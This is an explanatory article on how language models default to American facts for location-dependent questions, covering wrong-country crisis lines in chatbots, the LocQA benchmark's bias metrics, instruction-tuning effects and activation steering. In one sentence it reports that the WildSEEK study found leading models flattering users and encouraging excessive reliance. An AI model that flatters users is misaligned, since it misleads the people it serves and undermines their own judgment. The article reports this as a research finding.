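# Location-blind answers in language models: default countries, geographic knowledge gaps and accuracy under regional shift

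## Questions whose answer depends on where the user is

Many ordinary factual questions have a different right answer in each country. The emergency phone number, the legal age for buying beer and the last day of the tax year can all change at a border. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text written by people in many countries, yet they often answer these questions as though every user lived in the same country. A location-blind answer is one that stays the same even though the correct answer depends on where the user is. The harm is often small, such as a confused traveller or a late tax return, but it can be much greater in a medical or psychiatric emergency.

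### Crisis lines for the wrong country

In 2025 Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski published a test of 29 chatbots in *Scientific Reports*. Twenty-four offered mental health support, and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each chatbot a series of messages that rose from low mood to an imminent suicide attempt, following the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common tool for assessing suicide risk. According to *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, an account from the researchers' own Wroclaw Medical University, they checked whether each chatbot gave a correct emergency number, advised contacting a specialist, responded consistently and responsibly, and clearly stated its limits.

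Of the 29 chatbots, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those at first gave numbers for services in a different country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Most of the wrong numbers were American. Even after being told the country, only slightly more than half of the apps gave the correct local number, according to Pichowicz, quoted by the Polish Press Agency in Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*. A user in Poland might therefore get a number that does not work there, although the emergency number 112 and a free round-the-clock crisis line for adults both do.

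No chatbot met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response. They rated 15 as marginal and 14 as inadequate, for several reasons besides the phone numbers. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, had low-to-moderate concerns about the method. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that the prompts may not resemble what people really write, though she thought the results were relevant. The results are also harder to apply to language models because the study tested finished apps. An app's developer can write a fixed crisis message with an American number in it, in which case the model did not choose the number.

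Chatbots have changed since then, but their crisis replies can improve without becoming more local. The review by Elbarbary and colleagues describes an earlier comparison of seven chatbots between spring 2023 and summer 2024. Their replies about suicide had become deeper and more accurate. They also put more emphasis on 988, a crisis line that serves the United States and Canada, which doesn't help a caller in Wrocław. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to any resources.

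### The correct answer as a function of place

The correct answer to a question can be written as A(q, c), where q is the question and c is the place that matters to the person asking. This notation comes from *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), which introduces LocQA, a test set of questions whose answers depend on c. The answers to the questions below also vary with c, unlike the answer to "What is the largest ocean on Earth?", which is the same everywhere.

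| Question q | United States | A second place | A third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the emergency number? | 911 | 112 in Spain | 999 or 112 in the United Kingdom |
| What is the legal drinking age? | 21 | 18 in most English-speaking countries | 19 in some Canadian provinces |
| When does the tax year end? | 31 December for calendar-year taxpayers | 5 April in the United Kingdom | 30 June in Australia |

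A locale is a country or region where a given set of local facts holds. A question is locale-ambiguous if its answer depends on a place it does not name. All three questions in the table are locale-ambiguous.

Some questions have more than one right answer in the same place. According to the European Commission, 112 became the single European emergency number in 1991, but national numbers remain in use. EENA's *What's 112 all about?* lists the United Kingdom among the countries where 112 works, and British callers can also dial 999. In the United States, the IRS, the federal tax authority, lets some taxpayers use a fiscal year that ends on the last day of a month other than December. Tax years are simpler in Britain and Australia. The British government's page *Deadlines* gives 5 April 2026 as the end of the last tax year, and *Tax time*, on the Australian government portal myGov, gives the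 year as 1 July to 30 June.

The drinking age differs between Canadian provinces, so in Canada c has to be a province rather than the whole country. The American figure of 21 is strictly the minimum age for buying alcohol, and the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, traces it to a 1984 act of Congress. Legislatures can change such rules, so A(q, c) also holds only for a given date.

A location-blind model puts one fixed answer, a, in place of the whole function. How often it is right then depends on who asks. If w(c) is the share of users in place c, the fixed answer is correct for this share of them:

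Σ_c w(c) · 1[A(q, c) = a]

The term 1[…] equals 1 where the condition in the brackets holds and 0 where it does not, so the sum adds up the shares of the places where a is right. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who ask for the emergency number are in the United States and 30 are in Spain. A model that always answers "911" is right 70% of the time but wrong for every user in Spain, which the average does not show. Researchers who study spatial shift, a change in the region that questions concern or come from, analyze this problem mathematically in more detail.

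### How a model comes to hold a local fact

A language model holds what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than in a table like the one above. Developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights after each round of predictions. Facts that appear often in the text tend to leave a usable trace in the weights, but the country a fact applies to may leave a much fainter one, because people omit what their readers take for granted. For example, an American writing for Americans tells them to call 911 without adding "in the United States".

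This training produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Developers then train it to follow requests, using examples of requests with good replies and usually ratings of its answers. Chatbots run on the resulting instruction-tuned models.

A model that relies only on its weights answers closed-book. With retrieval, software fetches documents or data when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval can correct a helpline number that has changed since training, but the search still needs the user's location, because searching for "suicide helpline" without a country may well return another country's page.

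### Noticing, locating and recalling

To answer a locale-ambiguous question well, a model has to detect that the answer depends on place, identify which place applies, and recall the fact for that place. It can fail at any of these steps.

A model that does not notice that an answer depends on location presents one country's fact as though it held everywhere. For example, it may say that the tax year ends on "31 December" without naming a country. A model that does notice, but cannot tell where the user is, can reasonably ask, state which country it is assuming, or list answers for several countries. In the LocQA tests, one model was asked in Korean about "my international phone code". It replied that the code depended on the location and gave those for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count the American code as a gratuitous intrusion. That criticism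 is fair for a question in Korean, although a reader in Seoul would still find the right code. In a crisis, a long list or a question back to the user works less well.

A model can answer for the wrong place. When asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model answered "911", which is correct in Mexico, a Spanish-speaking country, but wrong in Spain. Another model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date for the American constitution, 17 September 1787, even though the United States is not a French-speaking country.

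Recall fails when the model identifies the user's location correctly but lacks the local fact. It may place a user in Poland but give an outdated or made-up helpline number. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen distress and erode trust.

A user who sees a wrong number cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the local fact or has used another place's fact instead. Researchers separate the two by asking again with the place named. If the model now answers correctly, it had the local fact but didn't use it, which is a selection failure. If naming the place doesn't help because the model lacks the local fact, that is a knowledge failure. Selection failures call for a better signal of where the user is or better use of existing signals, while knowledge failures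 call for more local text in training or for retrieval.

The test is good but imperfect, because a model may fail to produce a fact when the question is in a different language from the one it learned the fact in, and a strong default to American answers can persist even when the question plainly states the country. A wrong answer after the country is stated is therefore weaker evidence than a right one. In the crisis-line study, the apps that gave the correct number only after the country was stated fit the pattern of selection failure. Those that still got it wrong may have lacked the number, or may have repeated an American one regardless of the country.

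A correct answer can also hide a model's default country. To explain the difference between knowing a fact and selecting it, Mor-Lan and colleagues imagine a model that knows the drinking age in Indonesia but defaults to American norms when asked in Indonesian. By their own data, the drinking age in Indonesia is 21, the same as in the United States, so this model would answer correctly and nobody would notice the default. They call it a collision when two locales share a correct answer. Collisions hide which locale the model assumed, so anyone counting American answers has to allow for them.

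Researchers mark a model's replies against reference answers, called gold answers. For LocQA, annotators who spoke the languages wrote a gold answer for each question and locale, and a second annotator checked it. People can mark a few hundred free-text replies by hand, but tests of many models produce far more, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each reply and decides which gold answers it contains. The judge receives the gold answers along with the reply, so it doesn't have to supply facts such as Bolivia's emergency number. LocQA used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and the researchers agreed with 92% of the 80 judgments they checked.

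### Signals of place

A model can locate a user only from what it reads. The clearest signal is a named place, as in "I live in Turkey", and a prompt that includes one is called explicit. An implicit prompt only hints at the place through its language or wording. A user who writes "colour" probably isn't American, but could be from Britain, Australia or several other countries. A user who gives a price in dollars could be in Canada, and one who gives a price in pesos could be in any of several Latin American countries.

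The company that runs a chatbot can often estimate a user's location from the internet connection, the phone's settings or the account, and can add it to the text the model reads before the conversation starts. If the company leaves it out, the model has no other way to look it up.

Most messages give some clue to the user's location through their language, and many people who build or test multilingual models treat language as a stand-in for place. But some languages narrow down the location far more than others. LocQA covers countries with at least a million native speakers of one of its 12 languages. Among these, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese each correspond to a single country, Portuguese to two, English and French to seven each, and Spanish to 20, including the United States. These counts understate the ambiguity because the million-speaker rule leaves out many smaller places.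 French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries with different laws and phone numbers, including Switzerland and Haiti.

People also travel, and many write to chatbots in a language that is not their own. A Spanish tourist in Warsaw who asks for the emergency number in Spanish needs the number for Poland, but if the same tourist asks about a tax return, they probably need the rules for Spain. Phone networks can tell which country a phone is in, and EU rules require roaming providers to text people who travel to another EU country about 112. A language model that receives only a sentence in Spanish does not have this information. If no place is named and the model gives a single answer anyway, the place whose facts it uses is its default locale.

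## Which country a model assumes when none is named

Researchers can find a model's default locale by asking a question that names no place and checking which country's facts the answer uses. *SituatedQA* (2021), an early test of this kind, found that question-answering systems heavily favored answers for the United States and India. LocQA (Mor-Lan et al., ACL 2026) applies the idea to 32 language models and 12 languages. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in half of all replies, about twice as often as the local facts would explain. Much of the excess comes from replies that list several countries' answers, which can be more useful than a single guess.

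### Questions without a place

Mor-Lan and colleagues began with about a dozen questions whose answers differ between countries but rarely change over time. Sixteen bilingual annotators then translated the questions and looked up the answers. The finished set has 44 questions, each in 12 languages. The questions cover facts such as the national currency, the shape of a stop sign, the first minister of defense and the usual greeting on the phone.

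The annotators answered all 44 questions for each of 49 locales, which makes 2,156 gold answers. A locale in LocQA is a country paired with a language, so Canada counts once for English and once for French. Switzerland and the United States also count twice, so the 49 locales cover 46 countries. The gold answer is "N/A" when a question has no answer for a locale, such as a question about the first president of a country that never had one.

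LocQA's questions must not reveal the location, so annotators had to avoid phrases such as "your country" and use the general Hebrew word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which would identify Israel. An Israeli asking how many seats the parliament has would probably write "Knesset", so real questions often contain more clues than LocQA's do.

Each model received a question with no instructions or examples and replied in its own words. The researchers avoided multiple choice to see what a model answers when it isn't given options. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all from 2025, along with many models whose weights anyone can download. The leading developers have since released newer models.

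### Measuring the default

A plain count of American answers would exaggerate the American default because of collisions, such as the drinking age of 21 that Indonesia shares with the United States. The US-bias score therefore subtracts the share of American answers that the local facts alone would produce. For a language L, it is

B_US(L) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[a_US(q) ∈ M(q, L)] − (1/(|Q|·|C_L|)) Σ_q Σ_{c∈C_L} 1[A(q, c) = a_US(q)]

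Q is the set of questions, and |Q| is its size. a_US(q) is the American answer to question q, and M(q, L) is the set of answers in the model's reply when the question is in language L. C_L is the set of locales for L. A(q, c) and 1[…] mean the same as in the previous section.

The term before the minus sign is the observed share, which is the proportion of questions on which the reply includes the American answer, alone or with others. The term after it is the expected share, which is the proportion of the language's gold answers that equal the American one. A model that picked one of the language's locales at random for each question and answered correctly for it would score zero on average. Mor-Lan and colleagues compute the score for each of the 11 languages other than English and take a simple average, so that Spanish, with its 20 locales, does not dominate the result. They also used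 their LLM judge to match answers that mean the same thing in different words, such as "1 de Enero" and "January 1st".

The regional lift compares countries that share a language. For a locale c, it is

B_R(c) = [N_model(c) / Σ_k N_model(k)] ÷ [N_data(c) / Σ_k N_data(k)]

N_model(c) is the number of questions on which the reply contains the right answer for c, and the sums run over all locales k of the language. A reply that fits several locales counts for each of them. N_data(c) is the corresponding count for the gold answers, except that an answer shared by m locales adds m to the count of each. This weighting is needed because a model that picked locales at random would give widely shared answers more often. A lift above 1 means the country is overrepresented in the model's replies, and a lift below 1 means it is underrepresented.

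A hypothetical test of two questions in a language with two locales, X and Y, shows how both scores work.

| Question | Answer in X | Answer in Y | American answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the emergency number? | 112 | 911 | 911 | 911 |
| What is the legal drinking age? | 18 | 19 | 21 | 21, 18 or 19 |

Both replies contain the American answer, so the observed share is 1.0. Of the four gold answers for X and Y, only the emergency number in Y matches the American answer, so the expected share is 0.25. The US-bias score is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

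X and Y never share an answer, so N_data is 2 for each and each has an expected share of 1/2. The replies contain a correct answer for X once (18) and for Y twice (911 and 19), so the observed shares are 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing by 1/2 gives a lift of about 0.67 for X and 1.33 for Y. The "911" reply counts toward Y's share, although the model may have given it because it assumed the United States, which uses the same number.

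### American answers in other languages

Across the 32 models, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies in languages other than English, compared with an expected 26%, so the average US-bias score is 0.24. Individual models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. A model that included the American answer in every reply would score 0.74, since the expected share cannot fall below 26%.

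Mor-Lan and colleagues sort the replies behind the score into five categories. The shares are averages across models.

| Category | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | Phone codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan, in reply to a question in Korean | 17.5% |
| Selection | Prefers the option that matches the American answer where the language has several valid ones | "911" in Spanish, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
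| Erasure | Replaces the local fact with the American one | The date of the American constitution, in reply to a question in French | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the United States | The number of verb forms in Spanish, with English alongside for comparison | 1.4% |
| Valid overlap | Gives a correct local answer that is also the American one | A drinking age of 21, in Indonesian | about 16% |

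The figure for valid overlap is 50% minus the other four figures. Erasure, the clearest kind of location-blind answer, occurred in roughly one reply in 15. Intrusion was more than twice as common, but in those replies the user also gets the right answer and has to work out which one applies.

The American default also varied with the subject of the question.

| Topic | Observed American share | Expected American share | US bias | Average distance of regional lift from 1 |
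|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The default was strongest for questions about the state and the country, which make up about half of the set and include the emergency number, the currency and the electric plug. Few countries share the American answers to these questions, so an American reply is usually wrong. The low score for law is weak evidence that models avoid the default there, because LocQA has only a handful of legal questions and some need just a yes or a no, such as whether it is illegal to carry pepper spray. As a result, more than half of the local answers match the American one, which leaves little room for a high score. Leisure and culture also has very few questions,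 among them whether the national soccer team has ever won the World Cup, so its large regional figure is based on little evidence.

### Large and small countries with the same language

A model that avoids the American answer can still choose the wrong country among those that share a language. In Spanish, the replies favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. In English, they favored the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

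Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each locale's average lift with the number of people there who speak the language, either natively or as a second language. A straight line explained 14% of the variation in lift (R² = 0.14), and a logarithmic curve explained 41%. On this curve, ten times as many speakers add 0.19 to a country's lift, so a country with 100 million speakers would have a lift 0.38 higher than one with a million. Lift therefore tends to be higher in countries with more speakers, but it rises much less than in proportion to their number.

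The researchers call the models "demographic probability engines", a strong description given that their curve leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. For example, they name Spain among the favored countries but not Colombia, which has more Spanish speakers. Population also tends to rise with other factors that could matter more directly, such as the amount of text written about a country.

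The neutral value of 1 also needs careful interpretation because it weights every country equally, regardless of population. A user-weighted measure, like the sum over w(c) in the previous section, would give a different result. If a model can give only one country's fact in answer to a question in Spanish, Mexico's will be right for more users than Honduras's. But Hondurans will then get the wrong answer nearly every time the two countries' facts differ, and the lift reflects this.

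### What instruction tuning changes

To see where the American default comes from, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models. The models had 4 billion to 72 billion weights and came from several developers, including Google (Gemma 3) and Alibaba (Qwen). A base model only continues text and may follow a bare question with more questions, so the team first gave both versions three short examples, translated into the test language, with answers that are the same everywhere: 2 + 2 is 4, the largest ocean is the Pacific and the planet closest to the Sun is Mercury.

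The tuned versions had higher US-bias scores than the base versions in every model family. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones, with or without tuning. But the regional lifts tended to move closer to 1 after tuning, so smaller countries were somewhat less far behind larger ones.

Both results might arise because tuned models list more answers. The researchers counted how many different answers, each valid in some locale, a model gave per question, and tuning raised that number for every model. A base model tends to give one answer, while a tuned model more often says that it depends and lists several, which adds smaller countries but also the United States. The growth in a model's lists correlated almost perfectly with its rise in US bias (r = 0.95). The correlation with fairer regional lifts was much weaker (r = 0.47, p = 0.146) and could be chance in a sample this small.

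The correlation of 0.95 has two possible explanations. Tuning may push models toward American facts, or it may make them list more answers of every kind, including the American one. Multiple-choice questions help to separate the two, because the model cannot list several answers. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, took multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries, removed the country's name and put them to Gemma 12B in six languages, including Greek, Korean and Arabic. The base model chose the local answer 47.6% of the time. After tuning on 6,000 English requests and replies translated into those languages, it did so 46.9% of the time. A stronger method, which trains the model to transfer its English abilities to other languages, lowered this to 44.3%. As training went on, the model also chose American or British options more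 often.

The direction matches LocQA, so longer lists are probably not the whole explanation. But ordinary tuning caused a loss of less than one percentage point, which suggests that much of the rise in LocQA comes from longer lists. The comparison is rough because Han and colleagues tuned a single model on a small set of examples, while developers use far more data and usually add training on ratings of replies.

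### How lists affect the score

The expected share in the US-bias score depends only on the gold answers, so it stays the same however many answers a model gives. But each extra answer is another chance to include the American one. Spanish is the extreme case, because the United States is one of its 20 locales. A model that correctly listed the answers for all 20 on every question would always include the American one, so it would get the highest possible US-bias score in Spanish without making any errors.

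In the invented case, the model could have lowered its score from 0.75 to 0.25 by answering "18" to the second question instead of listing three ages. That would have been worse for people in Y, where the age is 19. If the model had instead written "18 in X, 19 in Y and 21 in the United States", every user could have found the right age, but the score would still be 0.75. The judge counts an American answer even when the reply correctly labels it as American, though it leaves out answers mentioned only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US".

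Replies that list several answers also distort the regional lift. Suppose a language has three locales, two of which share an answer, and a reply gives both answers. The reply is right for all three locales, so each has an observed share of 1/3. The collision weights set the expected shares at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the lifts are 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67. A complete and correct reply therefore looks biased toward the locale whose answer no other locale shares.

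The judge also can't detect answers from most other countries, because it receives only the American answer and the gold answers for the language's own locales. In the Korean reply about phone codes, it can count the American code but not the Japanese one. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models consistently pick the United States as their point of comparison, but to show that, they would also need to know how often replies mention Japan, Britain or China.

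The researchers also repeated the whole evaluation with a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.99 for US bias, 0.95 for regional bias and 0.85 for framing, so the results do not depend on the quirks of one judge. Both judges followed the same rule about lists, though, so their agreement does not show whether that rule is a good one.

In 18.2% of replies, the judge found neither a local answer nor the American one. This share ranged from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew, and from 5% to 51% across models. Such a reply can be a refusal, a remark that the answer depends on the country, or something off topic. Each one lowers the observed American share, so models that often give no concrete answer get low US-bias scores. The correlation between the score and the rate of concrete answers was 0.80. A score near zero, like Falcon 3's, can mean that a model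 has no American default or that it seldom gives a concrete answer.

When the researchers recomputed the scores without these replies, the models stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is good evidence that such replies do not explain why some models score higher than others. However, the recomputed scores still combine replies that give one answer with replies that list several. Scoring the two kinds separately would show how much of the American default remains when a model gives only one answer.

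Whether a list of answers is a fault also depends on what the user needs. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) argues that no single format suits every user and application, and proposes pairing each answer with the interpretation of the question it belongs to. For a question about the tax year, the model would give each date with its country. An unlabelled list such as "911 or 112" is far less useful, but LocQA scores labelled and unlabelled lists the same way.

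### Replies that commit to one country

Other studies of the default country use methods less affected by lists. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese. Four of the models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded whether each one relied mainly on one country's rules, named several countries or stayed general.

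Without further instructions, the American models relied on US rules alone in 29% of their replies to English prompts. Most of the other replies compared countries or gave general information. When told to give only one answer, the seven models used American rules in 74.5% of their replies in English. The Chinese models did this more often than the American ones, at 81% against 70%, so the default in English does not simply follow the developer's home country.

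Chinese prompts gave a very different result. When the models had to give one answer, 53.3% of replies used China's rules, and most of the rest stayed general. The American models never used US rules in this condition, and the Chinese models did so in 5.6% of replies. This fits poorly with LocQA's finding that an American default carries over into other languages. Part of the difference comes from how replies are counted, since LocQA counts any reply that includes the American answer, while Wang and Suresh look for the country a reply mainly relies on. LocQA also asks for specific facts, while their prompts cover broad topics. Chinese may also be unusual because one country produces most of its text. Models may well fall back on American facts more often in languages that have less text or are spoken in many countries, but a test in two languages cannot show that.

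LocQA's US-bias score excludes English, the language of nearly all the questions in *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). *WildSEEK* evaluated three leading models on information-seeking questions that people had asked chatbots. A default American perspective was among the four most frequent failings, alongside flattering the user, encouraging too much reliance on the model and handling vulnerable people badly. The default therefore also appears outside LocQA's short, neutral questions.

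Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found an American default by comparing models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, instead of counting countries in replies. They gave three open models situations involving social norms, such as whether a host should open a gift at once, first with no country in the prompt and then with one of 75 countries named. In all three models, the activations with no country named were closer to those for the United States than to those for any other country. The example prompts are in English, so the result supports an American default in English but doesn't show whether the same default appears in other languages, such as Korean or French.

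Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location when a question depends on it, or state at the start which country an answer covers. They acknowledge that constant questions would annoy people and that long comparisons are hard to read. A single answer that names its country, such as "In the United States, the tax year ends on 31 December", avoids both problems and lets the user see if it covers the wrong country.

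### When the question names the country

Naming the place removes the ambiguity and generally helps. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the explicit-implicit localization gap as the difference in accuracy between prompts that name the place and prompts that don't. Mor-Lan and colleagues reran all their models with the locale in front of each question, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" A judge checked whether the reply gave the right local answer and whether it mentioned the American one.

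For each model, the researchers calculated the share of its errors that involved the American answer. This share was larger in more accurate models (r = 0.49 across all the models), and the correlation was stronger among those that got more than 70% of the questions right (r = 0.64). The weakest models should have had the largest share if models used American facts only when they lacked information about a country. The researchers conclude that the American default persists as models improve, and that larger models will not lose it automatically.

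A model can give the American answer in a larger share of its errors while making fewer errors of that kind. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives the American answer in 4 of its 40 errors, or 10%. A better model gets 90 right and gives the American answer in 3 of its 10 errors, or 30%. The share has tripled, but the better model gives fewer American answers to people who named another country. For a user in Mexico, the number of wrong answers matters more than the share that are American. The correlations are compatible with American-default errors becoming less common, but more slowly than other errors.

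The judge's instructions may also inflate the share, because any mention of the American answer counts. For example, a reply that gives a wrong figure for Mexico and adds the correct American figure only for comparison would count as an American error, even though the model did not confuse the two countries.

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) introduces LocalNewsQA, a test that does not single out the United States. It pairs the same English question, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", with two countries whose answers differ, and checks whether the model's preference moves to the right answer when the country changes. In the strictest version, the model must answer correctly for both countries, so a model that always gives one country's answer fails, whichever country that is. Listing many answers cannot help, because the test compares the probabilities the model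 assigns to a fixed set of options.

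## Why a model may know the local fact and not use it

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues measured how common selection failures are, then looked inside a model for the cause. Their opening example is the color of pumpkins, which are usually green in Japan. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but it answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. Japanese people learning English often make the reverse mistake, calling pumpkins green in English although they know that American ones are orange.

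### Four versions of each question

The researchers varied the language of each question and whether it began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". For Turkey, this gives four versions.

| | No place stated | Place stated |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | No clue to Turkey | Explicit prompt |
| Question in Turkish | Implicit prompt | Explicit prompt in Turkish |

The researchers did the same for Bangladesh, France and Russia. For the United States, where the local language is English, only the top row exists. Every question offered two options, one of them American, and the model had to pick the one that fitted the user's country. Models tend to favor an option because of its position, so they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options.

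The questions came from four datasets. The last two columns show how often Google's Gemma 2 9B picked the local option. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Example | No place stated | Place stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, from lists of common first names | Is my name more likely to be Sergey or Bill? | 55% | 91% |
| Cities, from lists of the largest cities | Do I more likely live in Chicago or Istanbul? | 47% | 100% |
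| o1-distilled, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | Is the most common alcoholic drink around here rakı or whiskey? | 48% | 84% |
| CulturalBench, an earlier test with the country names removed | Which style of festival is most fitting? | 74% | 88% |

The explicit-implicit gap is the accuracy of the explicit prompt in English minus the accuracy of the implicit prompt in the local language:

Gap = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(place + q_en) = y] − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(q_loc) = y]

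N is the number of questions, ŷ(…) is the option the model picks, q_en is the English question, q_loc is its translation, and y is the local answer.

Across seven models and five countries, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The average fell from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 points in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version. For GPT-4o, the gap was between 7 and 15 points in the four languages other than English. All seven models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

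About 60% of the test questions concern names and cities, and they require the model to guess something about the user. Once a prompt includes "I live in Turkey", choosing Istanbul over Chicago takes very little local knowledge. These questions mainly test whether a model infers the country from the language, while the question about rakı is closer to the facts that users ask for. When no place was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Declining is sensible when the user has given no hint of where they live, but the formula counts it as an error. LocalNewsQA, by Mukherjee and colleagues, avoids some of this ambiguity with a separate set of questions that name the country and so measure only recall.

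### Language skill and missing context

The gap compares an English prompt with a prompt in another language, so it mixes the effect of stating the place with the model's skill in that language. Writing a(language, place) for accuracy, it splits into two parts:

a(English, stated) − a(local, unstated) = [a(English, stated) − a(local, stated)] + [a(local, stated) − a(local, unstated)]

The first bracket is what the model loses by working in the local language when the prompt states the country. The second is the effect of stating the country, and only the second measures selection failure. Veselovsky and colleagues report the sum of the two for each model and language.

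For Aya 8B in Bengali, language skill probably accounts for part of the 68-point gap. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model scored at most 32% on the implicit prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It either chose the American option most of the time or often failed to give a usable answer. Across all languages, it gave no valid answer to 11–18% of the questions that named no place, depending on the dataset.

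But language skill cannot explain the gaps of 16 to 43 points for the United States, where both prompts were in English. Gemma 2 9B picked the American option only 52% of the time when it was not told where the user lived, which is surprising if it has a firm American default. The researchers suggest that English is too widely used to point to one country. A choice between two given options may also be a weaker test of a default than a free answer.

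Another experiment kept the prompt in the local language and added one word for a dish, currency, city or typical object from the country. For Turkey the words were "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" and "nazar", an amulet against the evil eye. In the published figures, the gap fell from 28 points to 14 on average across the seven models and the four languages other than English. One extra word does not improve a model's Turkish, so about half of the gap came from missing context. However, the extra word did not help Llama 3.1 70B in Bengali or Russian. And since "Istanbul" was also an option in the city questions, a model could sometimes have matched the word without working out the country.

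### Finding the layers where place takes effect

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer adds to them. The final activations of the last word determine what the model writes next. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into another to find out what information they carry.

Veselovsky and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes a patching experiment on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The main text of the 2026 published version omits it. The target prompt was in English, such as "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", and the model chose George. The source prompt was a Russian translation with the options labelled A and B. For each layer, the researchers ran the source prompt and saved the activations of its last word after that layer. They then ran the target prompt, replaced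 the activations at the same point with the saved ones, and let the model finish.

The different labels separate three outcomes:

- If the model still answers "1", the copied activations had no effect.
- If it answers "B", they carried the finished answer to the Russian prompt.
- If it answers "2", it has switched to the Russian name while still answering the English prompt.

Copying from an early layer had little effect, because later layers read the English text again and overwrote the change. Copying from a late layer produced the letter. Copying from the layers in between made the local answer in the target's own numbering much more likely, an effect that rose at about layer 23 and fell away at about layer 30. When the source prompt stated the country, the same layers showed a stronger effect. The researchers conclude that language and an explicit statement of the country act through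 the same mechanism, but language alone carries a weaker signal.

The activations copied in this experiment may have carried "the second option" instead of "the Russian option", because the source prompt was a plain translation of the target apart from its labels. Changing the labels does not rule this out, but a different kind of intervention can test it.

### Steering a model toward a country

Steering changes activations without copying an answer from another prompt. The researchers took many questions with "I live in Turkey" in front and the same questions without it, and averaged the activations of each group at one layer. The difference between the averages is the steering vector:

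v = mean h(with place) − mean h(without place)

While the model answers a new question that does not state the place, the software adds the vector to its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector is applied, and a negative α reverses its direction. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the vector between about layer 19 and layer 28 raised the share of local answers, and subtracting it moved answers toward the United States. The table gives the share of local answers reported in the published version of the study.

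| Country | No place stated | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country's own vector | Place stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 69% | 79% | 89% |
| France | 55% | 59% | 65% | 88% |
| Russia | 53% | 69% | 76% | 88% |
| Turkey | 56% | 68% | 70% | 92% |
| United States | 52% | 61% | 70% | 88% |

On average, a country's own vector recovers about half the gain from stating the place. This estimate may be slightly high, since the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each country. Vectors from English prompts also worked on questions in other languages. A vector built only from the name questions raised accuracy from 47% to 90% on the city questions, which also ask the model to guess where the user lives, but only from 74% to 80% on CulturalBench.

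With only two options, one of them American, the vector might work just by steering the model away from the American option. The preprint tests this with five options, one from each country. A model that ruled out the American option and guessed among the rest would score 25%. The average of the other countries' vectors raised accuracy to 57% for Russia, 54% for Bangladesh and 44% for Turkey, so for these countries it must do more than rule out the American option. For France, accuracy reached only 29% with that average and 31% with France's own vector.

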